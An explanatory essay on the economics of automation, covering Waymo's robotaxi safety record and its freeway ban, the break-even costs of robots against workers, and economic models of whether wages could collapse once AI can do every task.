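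Waymo's robotaxis give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). If a full-time taxi driver gives 80 rides a week, that is the work of about 6,250 drivers. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had. The company puts the reduction in crashes with serious injuries or deaths at 95%, according to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

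These are the company's own figures, and they depend on which human drivers it chose for the comparison. A difference of 82% over that distance is hard to explain by chance. We can't conclude much about deaths alone, because the US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have had only about three over the same distance.

But avoiding injuries is only part of driving well. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Nobody was hurt in the construction zone,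 but the department still called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering places where people were working.

Waymo had already tried to fix this. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, it suspended freeway rides in May after similar incidents, recalled 3,800 cars in June and returned to the freeways in July. CNN had also found hundreds of reports of robotaxis, including Waymo's, running red lights, entering crime scenes or ignoring emergency closures. Waymo described the problems as largely isolated.

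Driverless cars can have a low injury rate and still make strange mistakes. They don't get drunk, tired or angry, as people do in many crashes. But Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco says in WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* that they often can't understand context. A human driver who sees a row of patrol cars weaving slowly across every lane, for example, will probably guess that nobody should pass.

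Because Waymo's cars run much the same software, they have a weakness that human workers don't share. A fault in a few cars took the whole fleet off the freeways, whereas if one taxi driver ignores a road closure, the authorities punish only that driver. The pause cost Waymo freeway access in five of its 13 areas, which slows many airport trips. Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety expert, says airports are a huge part of the service's potential revenue. For now, Waymo tests on freeways outside California with a specialist behind the wheel.

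Even this favourable case took a long time. Holson points out that Waymo was driving on roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024. Warehouses and homes have no lane markings, and a robot there has to handle objects as well as avoid them. But developers of these robots can start with much better software than Waymo had in 2009.

### When is a robot cheaper than a worker?

An employer who could get a good enough robot would still compare its cost with a worker's. For a packing robot, the cost per hour is roughly

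$$\frac{P}{LH}+m+sw+rfk.$$

Here $P$ is the robot's price, $L$ its lifetime in years, $H$ the hours it works each year, and $m$ the cost of power and repairs. The robot needs a remote helper for a share $s$ of the time, at a wage cost of $w$ an hour. It handles $r$ items an hour and gets a share $f$ of them wrong, and each mistake costs $k$.

Some of these figures come from the trials. Ultra's robot handled 165 items an hour and needed help 3.6% of the time. The best available error rate, 4%, comes from a different robot doing a different task at Mercedes-Benz. SMARTmania reports that Apollo can work up to 22 hours a day with battery changes, so two shifts a day, or 4,000 hours a year, is a cautious assumption.

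The other figures are assumptions. The robot costs $100,000 and lasts five years. The company 1X offered its home humanoid, Neo, for $20,000 in 2025, and the higher price allows for a sturdier machine. Power and repairs cost $3 an hour. A worker costs the employer $25 an hour and packs just as fast, but gets only 0.5% of items wrong. If each mistake costs $1, the robot is much cheaper.

| Cost per hour | Robot | Worker |
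|---|---|---|
| Purchase | $5.00 | – |
| Power and repairs | $3.00 | – |
| Wages | $0.90 | $25.00 |
| Mistakes | $6.60 | $0.83 |
| Total | $15.50 | $25.83 |

If each mistake costs $10, because a customer returns the parcel or the contents break, the robot costs $74.90 an hour and the worker $33.25. The two cost the same when a mistake costs

$$k=\frac{25-8.90}{6.6-0.825}\approx\$2.79,$$

where $8.90 is everything the robot costs apart from mistakes, and 6.6 and 0.825 are the numbers of mistakes per hour. The higher this break-even figure, the more kinds of work the robot can do profitably. The next table changes one input at a time.

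| Change to the example | The robot is cheaper if a mistake costs less than |
|---|---|
| None | $2.79 |
| Robot works at half the speed | $1.25 |
| Robot works one shift instead of two | $1.92 |
| Remote help for 8% of the time | $2.60 |
| Price falls to a quarter | $3.44 |
| Mistakes fall from 4% to 1% | $19.52 |

In this example, the robot's error rate decides whether it is cheaper than the worker, and the price of its hardware matters little. Brooks expects that price to fall by a factor of four at most, according to Wladawsky-Berger, because a machine that lifts real loads can't shrink the way a chip can. Even a free robot would cost more than the worker if each mistake cost more than $3.65. Cutting mistakes to a quarter would help far more than cutting the price to a quarter, and it depends mostly on software, which may improve much faster than motors and gears.

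Even a robot that made no mistakes would have to work at about 36% of the worker's speed to be worth buying at these prices. Its software must also be cheap to run. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment in which the company Robocurve had GPT-6 Astra control robot arms that stood three bottles upright. With improved controls, the arms succeeded in all ten attempts, each taking about four minutes and costing an average of $12.72 in AI processing. That is about $190 an hour for a task a child could do in seconds. The original controls had cost $164.34 an attempt, however, so the cost may soon fall further.

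Mistakes do much more harm in some jobs than in others. A badly folded T-shirt takes ten seconds to refold, so it makes sense that laundries are among the first customers. A robot that drops one patient in a thousand would be unusable at any price. An employer may also give a robot only the part of a job where mistakes do little harm. The warehouse in the example might buy one robot to pack ordinary parcels for two shifts and let one of its two packers go. The other would still pack the glassware, sign for deliveries and free the robot when the tape jams.

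## If machines could do every task, would people still have jobs?

Suppose AI reaches human level and engineers also build robots as skilful and reliable as people. Hanson expected such machines to eventually displace people from almost all job tasks. Most of the reasons automation has spared jobs so far would then disappear. No remaining step of a job would need a person, and machines could take on any new work as soon as someone thought of it. If lower prices brought in more customers, employers could serve them with more machines. Economists still have one argument for human work that doesn't assume there are tasks machines can't do.

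### Comparative advantage

In 1817 the economist David Ricardo explained why a country gains from trade even if its neighbour makes everything more efficiently. His explanation relies on opportunity cost, which is what a producer gives up by making one thing instead of another. Suppose an economy produces only research and care.

| | Research per hour | Care per hour | Research given up for each unit of care |
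|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 units | 50 units | 2 units |
| Person | 1 unit | 2 units | 0.5 units |

The machine is far better at both research and care. But if a person moves ten hours from research to care, the economy loses 10 units of research and gains 20 of care. A machine can then provide 20 fewer units of care, which frees 24 minutes, and use that time to produce 40 units of research. The economy ends up with the same amount of care and 30 more units of research. So the economy produces more when people specialise in care, however good the machines are.

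The wage is another matter. If anyone can rent a machine for $10 an hour, a unit of care from a machine costs 20 cents. Nobody will pay a person more than that for the same care, so an hour's wage can be at most

$$2\times\frac{\$10}{50}=\$0.40.$$

Comparative advantage guarantees that people can find work, but not that it pays a living wage. People would earn $20 an hour only if a machine rented for $500 an hour.

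Whether 40 cents an hour means poverty depends on prices. Research costs 10 cents a unit in this economy, so an hour's pay buys two units of care or four of research. A person working alone for an hour could produce two units of care or only one of research, so the machines have made nobody poorer. But people also need food and housing, which require land, and cheaper machines don't create more of it.

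### Will machines stay scarce?

The economist Noah Smith, who writes the blog Noahpinion, has defended comparative advantage against readers who expect AI to become ever cheaper. He argues that using fewer physical resources to make something doesn't lower its opportunity cost. If an hour of computing could help cure a disease, its owner would charge a high rent for it, even if the chip cost little. This holds while there are too few machines for all the valuable uses. If companies can build as many machines as they like, they will keep building until the rent falls to roughly the cost of making and running one more.

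The price of a given level of AI performance has been falling fast. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists an estimate of 13-fold a year since 2023, and *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates five- to ten-fold a year. If the rent in the example fell 13-fold, the most a person could earn would drop from 40 cents an hour to about 3 cents.

The number of machines is growing more slowly than prices are falling. According to the Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the world's AI chips could do 4.6 times as much work for AI agents in mid-2026 as a year earlier, and Epoch AI expects that growth to slow. Chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on leading models, or billions on efficient open ones. Since an agent can work 168 hours a week, those on leading models could work as many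 hours as 140 to 720 million people with 40-hour weeks, compared with the more than three billion workers in the world. If human-level AI needed as much computing as today's leading models, there would be too few machines at first to do everyone's work, and rents could stay high for some years.

Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* argues that computing will remain scarce for longer. Transistor gates are now about 48 nanometres apart, and the smallest possible gate is about 0.34 nanometres wide, so Econlib concludes that density can rise only 140-fold. But 140 is a ratio of lengths, and shrinking transistors by that factor in both directions would fit about 20,000 times as many on a chip. Companies can also keep building chips after the chips stop improving. Econlib argues more convincingly that people find new uses for computing as it gets cheaper, which helps keep the rent up.

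### Restrepo's model

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo has worked out what happens to wages in the long run if computing keeps growing. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that enough computing can do any work, including physical work by controlling robots. The amount of a task $\omega$ that the economy completes is then

$$X(\omega)=L(\omega)+\frac{Q(\omega)}{\alpha(\omega)},$$

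where $L$ is human labour, $Q$ is the computing devoted to the task, and $\alpha$ is how much computing it takes to match one unit of human work.

He divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. The economy can't keep growing without more bottleneck work, such as producing energy, feeding people and advancing science, unless the price of that work rises without limit. He counts hospitality, literature and perhaps academic economics as supplementary, meaning that the economy could keep growing without more of them.

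Ricardo's argument might suggest that people would do all the care and machines all the research. Restrepo explains why that can't last if care is a bottleneck. Research would grow with the number of machines while care stayed fixed, so care would become more and more expensive until it paid to use machines for it too. Machines eventually do all kinds of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. A worker competing with them earns

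$$w=A\times\max_{\omega}\alpha(\omega),$$

where $A$ is what one more unit of computing earns, and the maximum is over the tasks that the worker can do. The best a worker can do is choose the task that saves the most computing. In the example, an hour of human care saves 0.04 machine-hours and an hour of human research saves 0.01, so people choose care and earn 0.04 × $10, or 40 cents. The ceiling on the wage has become the wage itself.

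People may keep some supplementary work forever because the computing needed to do it is worth more elsewhere. But that work will pay less than the computing would cost, since employers would otherwise use machines.

Workers' share of total income shrinks as computing grows. In the example, a billion hours of human work are worth as much as 40 million machine-hours, so workers earn half of all income if the economy has 40 million machine-hours and 1% if it has four billion. Restrepo's title comes from this result. If half of all people stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in his model an economy with abundant computing would hardly be affected.

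Total wages still never fall below their level before AI. Restrepo proves this by imagining that a group of workers leaves to set up a zone without AI, where they produce as much as people did before AI. Competitive markets already maximize total output, so the move can't raise it. The wages the group gave up must therefore have been at least as high as the value of what they produce in the zone.

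This holds only if labour and computing are the only scarce resources, because a zone that needed farmland would have to outbid the machines for it. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) raise this problem in *Discussion*. They also note that Restrepo compares full automation with none, whereas people today would be moving from partial to full automation and might lose by it. His guarantee covers workers only as a group. In his model, workers may earn a large premium while machines can't yet do their last remaining task, and they lose it suddenly when a program can.

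Thompson and colleagues also doubt that full automation will come soon. They cite a study of jobs that computer vision could already do, which found that people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of the systems halved every year. The price of AI performance has recently fallen much faster, by about 92% a year according to Epoch, but a company also has to pay for cameras and installation.

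The result would be very different if machines never mastered one essential task. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that if computers can't do some essential physical work at any cost, people keep doing it no matter how much computing power there is. By Restrepo's definition of a bottleneck, that work would then become more and more valuable, so plumbers, for example, could be the best-paid people in the world until robots could do their work.

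### Could wages fall below the cost of living?

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, and his colleague Donghyun Suh rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines take over the simplest first. While some tasks remain for people, new factories and equipment make each worker more productive, which raises wages. If there is no limit to the complexity of human tasks and machines take them over slowly enough, wages can rise forever. If there is a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages may also fall earlier if automation moves faster than investment. A brain has a finite number of neurons, so it is hard to see how the tasks it can do could be endlessly complex.

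In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek puts the last stage into a single formula,

$$Y=A\,F(K,\,L+M),$$

where $Y$ is output, $A$ is the level of technology, $K$ is ordinary capital such as buildings, $L$ is human labour and $M$ is machines that can do anything a worker can. Adding machines then affects wages in the same way as adding people. Before the Industrial Revolution land was scarce and there were always more people, so most people stayed poor. Afterwards labour was the scarce factor, and average pay rose to about 20 times what people need to survive. If companies can manufacture labour, it will not be scarce any more.

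Land might then matter again. Matthew Barnett, in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, adds it to a standard model of the economy:

$$Y=A\,L^a K^b W^c,\qquad a+b+c=1.$$

Here $L$ counts AI workers as well as people, and $W$ is land, or anything else that investment can't increase. If labour and capital both grow by a factor of $\lambda$, wages change by a factor of $\lambda^{-c}$. With $c=0.1$ and a thousand times as much labour and capital,

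$$1{,}000^{-0.1}\approx0.5,$$

so wages halve unless technology doubles what everyone produces. That much progress seems quite possible if AI speeds up invention, and Barnett thinks wages may well rise for many years. But invention can't raise productivity forever. Growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply it by about $10^{129}$, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

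When wages fell too low in the past, people starved, and the shortage of workers pushed pay back up. AI workers need only energy and hardware, so pay could fall below what a person needs to eat without causing any shortage of workers. Barnett guesses the chance of this is about one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125. His model shows how it could happen, but the odds don't come from the model, and they also depend on when human-level AI arrives.

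### Are people like horses?

The economist Wassily Leontief suggested in the 1980s that workers might lose their importance to production as horses did when tractors arrived. Another economist, Gregory Clark, wrote in a 2007 book that the number of working horses in England peaked at about 3.25 million in 1901, long after the first railways, and fell below two million by 1924. Employers would still have used every horse at a low enough wage, but that wage no longer covered the cost of feed.

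*What about the horses* accepts that horses must have had a comparative advantage over engines in something, which didn't save them. An earlier post by the same writer, *AGI will not make labor worthless*, gives three reasons why people might do better:

- Engines could replace horses completely, but AI and people differ in what they can do.
- People can use new technology and equipment to become more productive, and horses can't.
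- People own the AI and will spend their gains partly on things that other people make.

The first reason contradicts the assumption that machines can do every task, except where customers want a person. The second has protected workers for two centuries, but it won't keep wages high if machines can use the same equipment and do the same work for less. A reader commenting on *What about the horses* adds that a new worker takes about 20 years to raise and train, while a copy of an AI worker takes about 20 minutes to start.

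The third reason is the strongest. Horses owned nothing, so when their work lost its value they had no other claim on what the economy produced. People can own shares, vote and pass laws, but those are mostly ways to get an income without a job.

### Customers who want a person

Some customers won't accept a machine however good it is. If someone will pay $30 for an hour with a human carer and would refuse a machine even if it were free, the carer's wage no longer depends on the cost of computing. Sport is the clearest example. Thompson and colleagues point out that fans value athletes' struggle and achievement, which no amount of computing can supply. Chess programs have been better than the best players for decades, yet human championships still draw the crowds. In the interview *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), Imas and Phil Trammell of Epoch AI discuss a "relational sector" as something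 that might remain scarce.

Restrepo doubts that such preferences are very strong. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a much better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. The history of transport supports him. Passengers were slow to trust automatic elevators, but hardly anyone misses the operators now, and driverless taxis already have many customers. Customers seem to insist on a person mainly when that person is part of what they are buying, as with a singer or a priest.

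The number of jobs left would depend on how much people spend on human services. If the owners of machines received nearly all income and spent a tenth of it on these services, workers would earn about a tenth of all income, no matter how many machines there were. That share could grow, since people tend to spend more of their income on healthcare, entertainment and education as they get richer. But *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that people still keep horses, largely for entertainment, though far fewer than before the car.

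### Jobs that the law protects

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) disagrees with Restrepo, arguing that the economy will still need people to decide what machines should aim for, check the results and accept liability. Fortune (2026) describes a similar idea, a company in which AI does all the work and the remaining people hold it accountable.

Checking is also a task, however, so machines that can do every task can check each other's work. The law can still require a human signature. Hospitals still compete for radiologists partly because they want a doctor to take legal responsibility. But one person can sign for many machines. If a radiologist who used to report on 50 scans a day signed 500 machine-written reports instead, a hospital with the same number of scans would need only a tenth as many radiologists. Each would have less than a minute per report, which is too little time to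 check much. A company can also bear the responsibility, as Waymo did when California banned its whole fleet from the state's freeways.

Licensing can protect jobs more directly. In 1949 New Jersey banned drivers from filling their own tanks, and the ban kept petrol-station attendants in work for more than 70 years. Oregon passed a similar law in 1951 but relaxed it in 2023 to let drivers anywhere in the state serve themselves. Professions with more political influence may keep such protection for longer. Even Situational Awareness' *From GPT-4 to AGI*, which predicted in 2024 that AI would be able to do nearly all office work by 2027, accepts that regulation could easily slow AI's spread in medicine and law.

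A society could also decide to reserve some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh, quoted in Nottingham's *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. They calculate that enough such jobs could keep labour scarce and wages rising even after machines could do everything. Everyone else would pay for this through higher prices or taxes, and a country that reserved many jobs might lose business to one that didn't.

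### Living without wages

If wages collapsed, people could still live on what they owned. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much better off, because wages are only one source of income. They run a company that works on automating jobs, so they have a reason to present this optimistically. But in the United States, the richest tenth of households own close to nine-tenths of all shares, and many people own none.

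Imas objected in Fortune that if nobody works, nobody can buy what the machines make, but that would be true only if wages were people's sole income. The machines' owners could still buy them, and so could everyone else if governments shared out the proceeds. Restrepo suggests treating computing as a public resource, like land, and distributing what it earns. Alaska does something similar with oil, investing part of its oil revenue in a fund that has paid every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. The dividend has usually been between $1,000 and $2,000, far too little to live on, but a fully automated economy would have much more to share.

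Voters would have to win such a policy and then keep it. Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AI might gain overwhelming political power. Workers have often won concessions by striking, but a strike achieves nothing if the economy runs just as well without the strikers.

### The drop-in remote worker

The strongest case for one-for-one replacement is based on the drop-in remote worker. Situational Awareness describes this as an AI agent that joins a company as a new employee would, reads its documents, messages colleagues, attends video calls and works alone on projects for weeks. Current AI tools require a company to change how it works before they save much money. A drop-in worker would fit into an existing job, so employers could adopt it almost at once, perhaps before they had finished reorganising around the older tools.

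Building one requires the ability to use a computer as people do, the ability to work on long problems, and a way to learn about a particular company. Agents have made good progress on the first two. The third, learning on the job, remains largely unsolved, and even the best models still fall short of Epoch's standard for employees.

Even a perfect AI worker could take over few jobs completely if it had no body. For Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work*, Barnett had a language model sort the tasks in a large American database of occupations by whether people could do them remotely. About 34% of the tasks qualified, but all five of the most important tasks did so in only about 13% of occupations. In the other occupations, software could do part of the job, but someone would still have to be there in person. If robots lagged behind software, people might move into in-person work.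 In the most extreme case in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, pay for cognitive work in 2030 is 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, while other wages grow faster than they otherwise would.

There is some evidence that remote jobs are easier to give to software. A 2025 paper by Gregor Schubert, listed by UCLA Anderson Review, found that companies that had gone remote adopted generative AI faster. Those that had found remote work hard to manage were more likely to cut their remote hiring once AI tools arrived. But AI often takes over tasks without taking over a whole job. In a survey by Epoch AI and Ipsos, one in five American workers said AI now does work they once handed to a colleague or contractor.

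The main objection to one-for-one replacement is that a company with cheap, copyable workers would have little reason to keep the same jobs. Jobs are designed largely around human limits. A person can work only about 40 hours a week, can master only one or two specialities, and needs time to explain things to others. *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that AI workers would have none of these limits. A company could copy its best engineer a thousand times, or copy a whole team that works well together, and pool what all the copies learn. Copies of a single AI chief executive could replace Google's 30,000 middle managers. Patel is only 25% sure that this is roughly how such firms will work, but his basic point doesn't depend on the details.

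A company with 12 people in its accounts department might start by replacing each of them with an AI agent that has its own inbox. Within months, someone would notice that the agent that approves invoices and the agent that pays them don't need to send each other forms. The company might then run two copies of an agent for most of the month and 50 on the last day, and no single copy would be the payroll clerk's replacement.

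Something similar happened when factories switched to electricity. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor that turned the same shafts and belts, and gained little. The big gains came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. Software is easier to rearrange than a factory, so companies may pass through one-for-one replacement much faster, or skip it.

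A robot is harder to share in this way because it can be in only one place at a time, so a care home might well replace its night-shift assistant with a single robot. One-for-one replacement is therefore most likely to last in jobs where somebody has to be present, which include many of the jobs that machines are furthest from doing.
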